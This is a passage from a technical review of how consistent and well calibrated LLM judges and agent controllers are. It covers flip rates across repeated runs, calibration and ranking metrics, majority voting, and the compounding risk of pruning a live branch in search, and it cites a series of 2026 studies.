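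Finally, the provider may replace the model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that hosted models change over time, sometimes without notice, but they did not measure how much this matters. Yagubyan's two judges give some idea of the possible effect. They come from the same company and had almost the same average flip rate, but their majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions (kappa 0.51). A developer can detect such a change by saving a set of decision points and rerunning them at intervals. Comparing old and new models directly isn't always possible, because providers also withdraw versions. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had to drop a planned comparison when an older Gemini model became unavailable during the study.

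### How often judges flip

The following figures all come from models judging finished answers. Norman and colleagues tested 16 models at temperature zero, with three to five runs per item. Mean test–retest agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences. It was 0.911 on JudgeBench, where the items are harder and one answer is objectively correct. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect than repeating the run, changing a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not hold for controllers that reason at length before deciding.

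Flip rates differ widely between models, so an average can mislead. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on Google's cloud service and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because all four ran on the same platform, we can't tell from this study how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the way the service runs them.

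The flips also fall on a small share of the items. In Ayyagari's test on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall flip rate of 4.9%, but a rate of about 40% on the comparisons where it ever changed its verdict. Together, the two figures imply that it wavered on only about one comparison in eight. Yagubyan's results have the same shape. The median question had a flip rate of 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, while 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20% and one reached 56%. (The judge could also declare a tie, which is how the rate could pass 50%.)

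Zhao and colleagues link changes in a judge's verdict to difficulty. Their judges compared a correct and an incorrect piece of code, then compared the same pair again with a new random seed. The table gives the consistency rates.

| Task | GPT judge, all items | GPT judge, easy items | GPT judge, hard items | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code | 92.6% | 97.8% | 85.6% | 65.8% |
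| Generating code | 85.1% | 93.1% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| Generating tests | 69.9% | 87.8% | 62.4% | 50.4% |

The small Qwen model's verdicts on tests were no more repeatable than coin tosses, which match half the time. The researchers suggest that hard items are closer calls, so slight variation can change the verdict. The arithmetic supports this, because two runs match 98% of the time if a model picks one option with probability 0.99, but only 52% of the time if that probability is 0.6.

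This clustering is a problem for pruning, because a rule that keeps the best B branches discards the branch ranked B + 1 even when its score is almost the same as that of the branch ranked B. Yagubyan's judges also scored single answers out of ten, and repeated scores for the same answer varied enough to give any one score a margin of about ±1.2 points. If priority scores are as noisy, a branch with an 8 could easily beat a branch with a 9 if both were scored again. Closeness doesn't explain every flip, though. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, the gap between the model's scores for the two options was a poor to moderate predictor of which verdicts would change when the answers switched places. Ranking pairs by this gap put a changing pair above a stable one 52% to 74% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 50% for guessing.

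Sometimes a judge returns no usable verdict, and the surrounding software has to handle the gap. Qwen3-4B, another judge in Zhao and colleagues' study, gave a readable choice in only 44% of cases and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. When Yang and colleagues had two judges debate, their program recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer. A similar default in a controller could prune a branch or end a run when the model had made no such decision. After about 24% of Gemini's free-text verdicts were unreadable in a pilot, Ayyagari reduced this risk by making the model fill in a fixed form.

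### Repeated runs of whole agents

Two studies have tested agents that choose their own steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from more than one document. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a document, or finish with an answer, so it decided when to stop. Each model attempted each question ten times at temperature 0.7.

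The ten runs produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The runs also stopped at different points, with Claude's shortest run averaging 22% fewer steps than its longest, and Llama's 65% fewer. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

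In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any differences came from the models. The sequences of tools were fairly similar across runs, averaging 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same tools in the same order. The details the models passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped less (0.69). Vague tasks produced less similar sequences (0.79) than clearly specified ones (0.89). Yagubyan stresses that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, but the average run had only two or three tool calls, so this is weak evidence that early decisions are especially unstable.

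In both studies, inconsistent runs were more often wrong. Mehta's models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when they had used at most two different sequences, and 41% to 65% when they had used four or more. This is partly because hard questions cause both variation and errors. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude, which got most questions right every time.

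These experiments record whole runs, so they don't separate variation in decisions about what to do next from variation in the work itself. Neither gave a controller the same frontier repeatedly and counted how often it pruned, backtracked or stopped. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in what tools return can also send agents down different paths, even when the model always picks the most probable token. Fixed tools remove this source of variation, but it is present in everyday use.

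### What flips do to a workflow

Random flips in a judge's verdicts largely cancel out in a benchmark. When Ayyagari repeated the whole evaluation ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models ranked highest every time, because each model's position depended on many verdicts. A workflow doesn't average its decisions this way because it acts on each one before making the next.

If two runs of the same controller agree at each decision with probability 0.95, independently of the other decisions, they take the same path through 20 decisions with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. About half of such pairs separate by the fourteenth decision. For 90% of pairs to stay together through all 20, the two runs would have to agree at each decision with probability of about 0.995.

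Real flips cluster on close calls, so the true chance that two runs make all the same decisions may be quite different. If 18 of the 20 decisions are certain and the other two are coin tosses, average agreement is still 95%, but two runs match throughout only 25% of the time. An average over many tasks can mislead in the opposite direction. If half the tasks have no close calls and the other half have 90% agreement at every decision, the average is again 95%, but 56% of pairs of runs match throughout.

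Two runs can take different paths and still reach the same answer. One might open the clinic's schedule before the overtime records and the other after, and both can find the double bookings. Yagubyan's agents succeeded about as often whether or not they used the same search terms and dates each time. A different decision matters far more when it prunes a branch or ends the run, because the run can't undo it and the risk adds up with each decision. If the software asks after every round whether to prune the booking question, and the controller chooses to prune 20% of the time, the question has only about a one-in-three chance of remaining after five rounds.

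### Asking several times

Asking the controller several times and following the majority makes its decisions more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only on branches where the controller is usually right. If its answers are independent and each has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time.

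In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single trial matched the majority verdict of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. It took 3 trials on average to reach 90% agreement with that majority and 11 to reach 95%. For questions with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. At 11 calls per decision, a run with 20 decisions would need 220 calls for control alone. A verdict that matches the 50-trial majority can still be wrong, because that majority comes from the same judge.

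Taking repeated votes from the same model improves accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges, and found that using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The errors in repeated votes from Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, where 1 would mean that all the votes on an item are right or wrong together. Mehta found that taking the majority answer from three agent runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, apparently because an early wrong step often led several runs to the same wrong answer.

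Mehta found that disagreement between runs predicted failure better than the models' stated confidence, which was little better than guessing. When Mehta accepted an answer only if all three runs agreed, three of the four models were right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one percentage point in accuracy.

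A controller could use disagreement in a similar way by pruning a branch only when several calls all return "prune". The controller in the earlier table pruned 75% of dead branches and 20% of live ones. If those chances applied independently to every call, which is a generous assumption, requiring three "prune" verdicts would cut false prunes from 20% to 0.8% of live branches (0.2³) and still remove 42% of dead ones (0.75³). If errors were as correlated as in Yang and colleagues' tests, the improvement would be much smaller, because a model that misjudges a branch once will usually misjudge it again.

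### Consistent and wrong

Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a controller that prunes every branch has a flip rate of zero. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a test–retest agreement of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it also had the largest position bias in the study. Its choices between the two positions were 19 percentage points away from an even split, and its kappa with the correct answers on JudgeBench was only 0.29. A persistent position bias can also distort the order in which a controller pursues its branches.

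An irrelevant cue can make a judge more consistent but less accurate. Zhao and colleagues added a note that the first of two programs "communicates in a confident, constructive tone". On code generation, the consistency rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose from 59% to 86%, but its accuracy when the second program was correct fell from 44% to 8%, because the model reliably based its choice on the note.

Repeating a decision can't expose errors that a controller makes consistently, so testers also need reference decisions. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of required points, with the correct verdicts known in advance. The model marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing. A controller with the same leniency would tend to stop too early, even if its verdicts matched across repeated runs.

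Mistakes may be harder to notice in more consistent models. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it had followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 25% of Llama's. Anyone who relied on disagreement between runs to catch mistakes would have missed most of Claude's.

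## Do its priority scores put the right branches first?

Suppose the clinic model ranks the overtime records above the booking software in all ten of the manager's sessions, when it should check the booking software first. Its scores are perfectly repeatable, but every run starts with the wrong branch.

How accurate a score needs to be depends on how the system uses it. A system that keeps the five best branches after every step, as Tree of Thoughts did in the Game of 24, uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all would leave it with the same branches. A cut-off, such as the 2% in the earlier clinic example, requires accurate probabilities. If a controller gives the booking question a 1% chance when the true chance is 5%, it will wrongly prune that branch even if it ranks every branch correctly. The match between stated chances and what actually happens is called calibration.

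The probabilities themselves can also affect which branch should go first. Suppose the consultation notes have a 40% chance of explaining the longer waits and take nine units of effort to read, while the schedule has a 10% chance and takes one unit. If the model stops once it finds the answer, starting with the notes takes 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 9.6 units on average, and starting with the schedule takes 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The less likely branch should go first because it has a higher chance of success per unit of effort. A controller that only ranks branches by likelihood doesn't provide enough information to work this out.

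### Comparing labels with results

A prompt might tell a controller to label each branch "high", "medium" or "low", meaning an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of leading to the answer. A tester could then follow 100 branches to the end, whatever their labels.

| Priority | Stated chance | Branches | Led to the answer | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Medium | 50% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
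| Low | 20% | 30 | 2 | 7% |

The labels are in the right order, since "high" branches paid off most often and "low" ones least. But they all overstate the chances. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by taking the gap between the stated and observed rates in each group and averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |observed rateₖ − stated chanceₖ| = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.13 ≈ 0.27.

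The Brier score is the average squared distance between each stated chance p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the branch led to the answer and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here it is 0.229, and lower is better. A controller that gave every branch a 20% chance would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. It would beat the controller in the table on both measures, although its scores would not help choose a branch.

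Testers therefore need a separate measure of how well the scores rank branches. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), for example, uses AUROC for ranking and the other two measures for the probability values. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen live branch scores higher than a randomly chosen dead one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and for the controller that scores every branch 20%, and 0.69 for the controller in the table.

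Ties are a weakness of coarse labels. The table contains 1,600 pairs of one live and one dead branch. The labels order 824 pairs correctly and 224 incorrectly, and leave 552 tied. Ranking error is 48.5%, because it counts ties as mistakes. With 50 branches marked "medium", the software needs another rule to choose among them, perhaps their position in the list. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) describes a finer score, calculated from the probability that the model assigns to each possible label instead of the one label it writes. This score would break many ties, but only a comparison with results could show whether it broke them correctly.

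Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct with such a table. *SCRIBE* (2026) adjusts a model's 0 to 3 scores for an agent's subgoals to match how often tasks succeeded after each score. In the invented example, replacing 80%, 50% and 20% with 40%, 20% and 7% would bring the ECE on these branches to zero and the Brier score to 0.147. The AUROC would stay at 0.69 because the correction doesn't change the order of the branches.

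Collecting the data for the table is harder. A system normally pursues the high-priority branches and drops many of the low-priority ones, so its records don't show how often the dropped branches would have succeeded. To find out, someone has to follow a sample of them anyway.

### How well do agents estimate their chances?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 difficult software repairs. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run, they asked the same model that was doing the work how likely the run was to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 87% at the first checkpoint and 67% at the last, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. Across three models and three checkpoints, AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, so ranking runs by these estimates was little better than ordering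 them at random.

The models usually became less confident as they worked, but this didn't help identify the failures. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by an average of 46 percentage points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. A controller that dropped branches whenever confidence fell would have dropped many good ones.

The same study shows that estimates can be well calibrated and still rank repairs poorly. When GPT-5.2 Codex reviewed finished repairs, its estimates had an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated chances to observed ones, reduced this to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, and rescaling can't improve that. A manager could use the corrected estimates to predict roughly how many repairs would fail, but they would be little help in identifying which ones.

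These figures compare runs on different tasks, whereas a controller compares branches of one task. A model could do well at comparing runs across tasks by recognising easy tasks or noticing that a run is nearly over. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to separate these effects. An agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B stated its chance of eventual success at every step in simulated household tasks, text games and an online shop called WebShop. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 before training, and between 0.68 and 0.85 after Hathidara trained it to match its estimates to the final outcomes of recorded runs.

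Much of that improvement was possible without judging the work. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and it beat the trained agent in two of the three settings. When Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the trained agent still scored 0.63 to 0.81, so it had learned more than those two features. In live runs, it predicted from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is the comparison closest to choosing between branches.

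Even a well-calibrated estimate of a branch's chance of success may be the wrong basis for its priority, because a useful priority reflects what more work on the branch would change. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed runs of household tasks to a saved point and then tried each available action from there. At points where a trained predictor put the chance of failure above 70%, handing over to an expert was the best action in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The predictor gave both kinds of case similar scores because it estimated only what would happen if the agent carried on. In the same way, a branch that will almost certainly confirm a result the clinic model already has would score highly on chance of success but have little value.

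### Ranking by measured gain

Gains come in different sizes, so a tester who measures them needs to compare two whole rankings. Kendall's tau does this pair by pair. If C pairs appear in the same order in both rankings and D pairs appear in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs).

Identical rankings get 1, reversed ones get −1, and 0 means that equal numbers of pairs agree and disagree.

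Suppose the four branches on the clinic's frontier, from most to least useful, are booking, overtime, notes and arrival times. A controller that ranks them overtime, notes, booking, arrival times gets four of the six pairs right and two wrong, so τ = 0.33. Another that ranks them booking, arrival times, notes, overtime gets three right and three wrong, so τ = 0, even though it puts the most useful branch first. Tau gives every pair the same weight, so it is more useful to a manager who will work through most of the list than to one who has time for a single branch.

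If either ranking contains ties, researchers generally use a version called tau-b. With P pairs in total, of which T₁ are tied in one ranking and T₂ in the other,

τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)).

Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used tau-b in *IF-MAP* to check priorities against measured gains. The priorities were meant to help developers choose which part of a system to improve, but the same test would work for branches. They studied six workflows that each divide a task among two to five model roles, such as writing code and testing it. For each role, they reworded the instructions in up to ten ways and ran the whole workflow to see how much its error rate changed. A simple linear model combined these changes into one score per role, estimating how strongly the final result responds to changes in that role.

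They then improved every role in turn, including those with low scores, and measured the gain on separate questions. The average tau-b between scores and gains was 0.741 when they rewrote the instructions. When they gave each role a stronger model instead, it ranged from 0.708 to 0.804, depending on the model.

For comparison, Mao and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 read the logs of failed runs and name the role responsible, then ranked the roles by how often it named them. Two versions of this method had average tau-b values of 0.272 and 0.186. The role that makes the mistakes isn't always the one where more effort would help most. On MBPP, a set of Python exercises, both versions most often named the role that wrote the code. Rewriting that role's instructions raised accuracy by 3.0 points, while rewriting the tester's raised it by 7.9.

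Reading the logs was still better than guessing. The blame rankings and the measured scores had the same top-ranked role on three of the six workflows. Improving the top-ranked role in the blame rankings gained an average of 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 for a role picked at random and 3.8 for the role with the highest measured score.

The tau values are coarse, because a workflow with two roles has only one pair to put in order. A higher tau also didn't guarantee a better first choice. A simpler way of scoring the same measurements raised tau-b from 0.741 to 0.774 but lowered the gain from 3.8 to 3.6 points. The measurements also took many runs. With three rewordings per role instead of ten, tau-b fell to 0.289.

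### Random and consistent mistakes

A ranking error of 30% could mean that the model misranks each pair 30% of the time, or that it always misranks the same 30% of pairs. Asking the model again helps only in the first case. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart when a model ranks its own solutions.

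Take one correct and one incorrect solution, and let p be the probability that the model scores the incorrect one at least as high. Let Z be 1 when that happens and 0 when it doesn't. The ideal value of Z is always 0, but its average is p, so the squared bias is p². Because Z can only be 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p). The two add up to the error:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

Averaging each term over all the correct–incorrect pairs splits the whole ranking error into the same two parts.

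If the model compares each pair three times and follows the majority, its answer is wrong when two or three of the comparisons are wrong. If the comparisons are independent, this has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| Chance of misranking once (p) | Squared bias | Variance | Chance of misranking by majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
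| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.784 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.972 |

As with repeated votes on a single decision, taking the majority helps only on pairs the model usually gets right. The variance alone can't show which pairs those are, because it is 0.21 whether the model is right 30% or 70% of the time. If half the pairs are of each type, the vote leaves the overall error at 50%, while the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.17 and the average squared bias rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

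At a small budget, the squared bias includes some errors that more scoring would fix. For example, a pair with p = 0.3 contributes 0.09 to it, even though repeated scoring would eventually put the pair in the right order. Repetition can't fix the errors that remain once the squared bias stops falling.

### Scoring candidates in random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, write 128 solutions to each problem and then score them. The problems came from a mathematics competition, a coding benchmark and a collection of puzzles. The researchers compared three ways of scoring. Pointwise scoring rates each solution on its own, several times, and averages the ratings. A tournament method called V₁ compares solutions two at a time and keeps matching those with similar scores. Their own method, SCORPIO, works like this:

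1. Shuffle the solutions and split them into groups of four.
2. Show the model one group at a time and have it compare the four solutions and rate each from 1 to 10.
3. Shuffle again and repeat, for M rounds in total.
4. Average each solution's M ratings and choose the solution with the highest average.

With N solutions in groups of K, M rounds of this take M × N / K calls to the model. Three rounds for 128 solutions in groups of four take 96 calls, compared with 384 for pointwise scoring, though each prompt is longer.

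One competition problem shows why scoring solutions in a group can help. The correct answer, the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, was 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 were right and 67 gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. When the model scored one of these wrong solutions alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 attempts. In one of these groups, another solution gave 1/576, and the difference led the model to identify the false assumption.

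This probably works less well when correct solutions are rare. A wrong solution has about a 73% chance of sharing its group with at least one correct solution when 45 of the 128 are correct, but only about a 5% chance when two are. The branches on a clinic manager's frontier also answer different questions, so a disagreement between them wouldn't reveal a mistake in the same way.

SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the better rival method's on the mathematics and puzzle problems, but all three methods reached similar accuracy on coding. The tournament was less consistent across repetitions, probably because it kept comparing solutions of similar quality, but it had a lower bias on coding. Larger groups weren't always better, and groups of eight increased the bias on coding problems.

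None of the methods came close to the ceiling of pass@128, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 128. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below it. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, but the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, so most of the remaining mistakes were consistent ones. The researchers extrapolated from a curve fitted to the falling variance and estimated that bias's share would reach 91% to 99% with much more computation.

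Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same problem. It made eight attempts at each command-line task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents, and used SCORPIO to compare summaries of those attempts. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. More scoring kept reducing the variance but stopped reducing the bias. Buvanesh and colleagues acknowledge that SCORPIO doesn't remove this bias, though a preliminary test suggests that a more capable judge can reduce it.

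An imperfect ranking can still be good enough to remove poor candidates. The researchers also tested a method that repeatedly merges several solutions into new ones. On coding problems, its accuracy fell by 6 points when the pool grew from 8 solutions to 128, partly because flawed patterns spread among the solutions. On one problem, the share of answers containing attempts to use an unavailable tool rose from 5.8% to 40%. When SCORPIO scored the pool after every round and the system dropped the lower half, these answers almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%. With this filtering, larger pools improved the overall results.

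### Scoring unfinished work

Those solutions were complete, whereas a controller has to score work in progress. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this too, with a prompt similar to a request for a priority score. They showed the model four partial solutions and the number of tokens each had left, and asked it to rate each one's chance of reaching a correct answer from 1 ("almost no chance") to 10 ("almost certain"). The system collected scores up to four times, every 2,048 tokens, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the unfinished solutions each time. If none of 128 solutions finished early, 41 would remain after the fourth round.

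Scoring each partial solution three times and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it once, raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points, so random error in the single scores had been making the search miss some correct answers. With GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems, the search was 10 points more accurate than the best competing method. On an easier mathematics test, it only matched a method that uses less compute and scores each branch by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

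These results cover the whole search, including the final choice among finished solutions. The competing searches made that choice differently, so some of the 10 points may come from better selection. The researchers measured bias and variance only for finished solutions and didn't check whether partial solutions rated 7 succeeded more often than those rated 5.

Older evidence shows how much a search can depend on its scores. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, Mendes and Ritter (2025) ran a shopping agent on 500 WebShop tasks, with one model proposing actions and another scoring them. With GPT-3.5 proposing, the agent succeeded on 26.4% of tasks when a small Llama model did the scoring and 40.6% when GPT-4o did. Keeping the Llama scorer but using GPT-4o to propose actions didn't help, and the agent succeeded on 25.8% of tasks.

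### Priorities for sub-questions

The clinic model has to rank questions, but there is very little direct evidence on how well models do this. A proper test would have a controller give every open question a priority before any work starts, pursue all of them whatever their priority, and compare the priorities with what each answer contributed. None of the studies above did this for sub-questions.

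The closest test is *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in which a model used the transcript of a doctor's appointment to draft either a clinical note or a list of diagnosis codes. The model then asked a simulated clinician the one question it predicted would improve the draft most, and used the short answer to revise the draft. It could ask up to five questions. Across 3,000 real appointments, the researchers measured how much the draft improved after each of 21,309 questions.

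Afterwards, the model rated every question from 0 to 5 on several scales, including how clinically important it was to fill the gap. This rating had a correlation of only 0.052 with the measured improvement, so it accounted for about 0.3% of the variation. How narrowly a question targeted a single missing fact had no significant link with improvement. The best predictor was the simulated clinician's confidence in the answer, with a correlation of 0.164, but that isn't available to a controller until after the question is asked.

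The true link between importance and improvement may be stronger than the measured correlation. The model had already chosen each question as the most useful one available, so the data contain few questions it considered pointless, and a narrow range of quality tends to weaken a correlation. The analysis also combined notes and diagnosis codes, although one correct code changes a code score much more than one correct fact changes a note score. The ratings measured clinical importance rather than expected improvement, and they weren't used to choose the questions. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the drafts, asked and answered the questions, and judged the results, so its preferences may have raised or lowered the figures.

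The order in which the model asked its questions looks more favourable. Allowing one question raised the accuracy score for diagnosis codes from 31.4 to 38.7, allowing three raised it to 43.0, and allowing five raised it to 44.3. The first question therefore added 7.3 points and the last two added less than one point each on average, as one would expect if the model asked the most useful questions first. But the gains could also have shrunk because later questions overlapped with earlier ones, or because the model sometimes stopped before using all five. Asking the same questions in random order would help to separate these explanations, but Cohen and colleagues did not run that comparison.

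## How often does it prune the branch that held the answer?

Measured rates vary widely with the task and the pruning rule. Qian and colleagues, who developed the pruning method PAC-CF, report both extremes. In a route-planning test, a rule that kept the four highest-scoring of eight options lost the best option in 64% of the trickier cases. On the Game of 24, searches with a carefully chosen cutoff lost every route to an answer in 2.5% of runs.

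### Dropping needs more certainty than ranking

If the clinic model wrongly scores the overtime records above the booking software and uses the scores only to decide what to check first, it opens the schedule an hour late. If it uses the same scores to drop the booking question, it never opens the schedule and misses the correct diagnosis.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) makes this difference precise for a search in which a verifier decides at each position whether to continue or go back. If the verifier never abandons a live branch but often continues with dead ones, an exhaustive search will still find a solution, and the wasted work can't exceed the size of the dead branches it explores. But if the verifier abandons the branch that held the only solution, the search will fail no matter how long it continues elsewhere.

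A controller can use a small difference in scores to decide what to do next, but it needs a much larger difference before it discards anything.

### Survival over many decisions

As calculated earlier, a live branch that faces an independent 5% risk of being pruned at each of ten decisions has about a 60% chance of surviving them all. More generally, if a search keeps the branch with probability s at each level of a tree, the branch survives M levels with probability sᴹ.

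| Chance of keeping the branch at each level | 5 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels | 40 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

To keep the branch through ten levels 95% of the time, the controller needs s to be at least 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.995, so its false-prune rate at each level can't be higher than about 0.5%.

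The formula assumes that only one route leads to the answer. When a problem has several solutions, the search can lose one route and still succeed by another. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* uses the formula as a lower bound on the share of logic and graph-colouring problems that a search solves. A version that allows for several routes matched the results on one set of logic problems almost exactly.

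The formula also assumes that errors at different levels are independent, but a model that undervalues the booking question at one level will probably undervalue it at the next. In the extreme case where the model makes the same judgement every time, a branch that survives the first level survives them all, so the total loss stays at 5% instead of growing to 40%.

### Sixteen scores for every option

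Qian and colleagues measured these losses on the travelling salesman problem. They generated 24 maps of 50 cities and found the best tour of each with an exact solver. They then picked points along each tour and had Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model, score eight possible next cities 16 times each. Some of the points were "conflict" points, where the best next city is not the nearest. The table shows how often the best next city was not among those with the highest average scores, and on how many maps it was among them at every point tested.

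| | Best city lost, keeping 4 of 8 | Best city lost, keeping 6 of 8 | Maps with no loss, keeping 4 | Maps with no loss, keeping 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary points | 52.1% | 24.0% | 4 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Conflict points | 64.4% | 39.1% | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Keeping four of the eight cities at random would lose the best one 50% of the time, and keeping six would lose it 25%. The model's scores were therefore no better than chance at ordinary points and worse than chance at conflict points, perhaps because they favoured nearby cities.

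Averaging more scores removed random variation but left the order about as wrong as before. When the number of scores rose from one to 16, the average gap between the top-scored city and the best city at conflict points narrowed from 20.5 points to 12.3. But the best city's average rank stayed at 5.11 out of eight, and keeping the top four cities pruned the best one 64.4% of the time, up from 57.5%.

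The losses also compounded over each map. With a 24.0% loss at each of four ordinary points, the survival formula predicts that 33% of maps (0.76⁴), or 8 of 24, will have no loss, which is the number observed. At conflict points, it predicts that about four maps will have no loss when six cities are kept. Only one did, but with 24 maps a difference that size could be chance. A whole tour requires dozens of such choices.

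These results are strong evidence that averaging can't make up for a poor evaluator. They are much weaker evidence about whether it helps a good one, because this model apparently had no useful ability to predict which city came next.

### Why repeated scoring can't close the gap

The reason is the distinction between bias and random variation from the previous section. Qian and colleagues calculate how much bias a pruning rule can tolerate. Suppose branch A is truly better than branch B by Δ points, and the evaluator's long-run average score for any branch can be up to L points too high or too low.

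1. In the worst case, the evaluator underrates A by L and overrates B by L. Their average scores then differ by only Δ − 2L.
2. The controller sees the scores but not the true values. Two equally good branches could differ by up to 2L in their average scores if the evaluator overrates one and underrates the other.
3. To be safe, the controller should therefore drop B only if the gap it sees is greater than 2L.
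4. In the worst case, this happens only if Δ − 2L > 2L, so Δ must be greater than 4L.

The effective gap is therefore Δ − 4L, and random variation has to fit inside it. If u is the allowance for random error in a branch's average score, the controller can safely drop B when

2u(A) + 2u(B) < Δ − 4L.

The full result also subtracts a small tolerance for branches that are almost as good as the best. More scoring reduces u, which is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of scores, but doesn't affect Δ or L.

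Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the bias can be as large as 5 points. If A is worth 80 and B is worth 65, the effective gap is 15 − 20 = −5, so no amount of scoring meets the condition. If B is worth 50, the effective gap is 10. With a standard deviation of 10 points for single scores and a 5% risk of error, the researchers' formula would require about 560 scores for each branch. The formula is cautious, but few systems could collect anywhere near that many scores.

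When Δ is 2L or less, the task can be impossible for any method that relies on the scores. Suppose A is worth 80 and B 70, but bias gives both an average score of 75. If A were worth 70 and B 80, bias could again give both an average of 75. The scores would look the same in both cases, so no method could use them to tell which branch to drop.

When the true gap is between 2L and 4L, a method may be able to identify the better branch, but this rule can't guarantee it. Qian and colleagues simulated the rule with the worst possible bias and 5,000 scores per candidate. The rule removed all the weaker candidates when L was 23% of the true gap, 56% of them when L was 24%, and none when L was 25%. It never removed the best candidate.

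### Setting the cutoff from past runs

Nobody knows L in practice, so PAC-CF measures how far valid branches fell behind the leader in earlier searches and prunes only branches that fall further behind than that.

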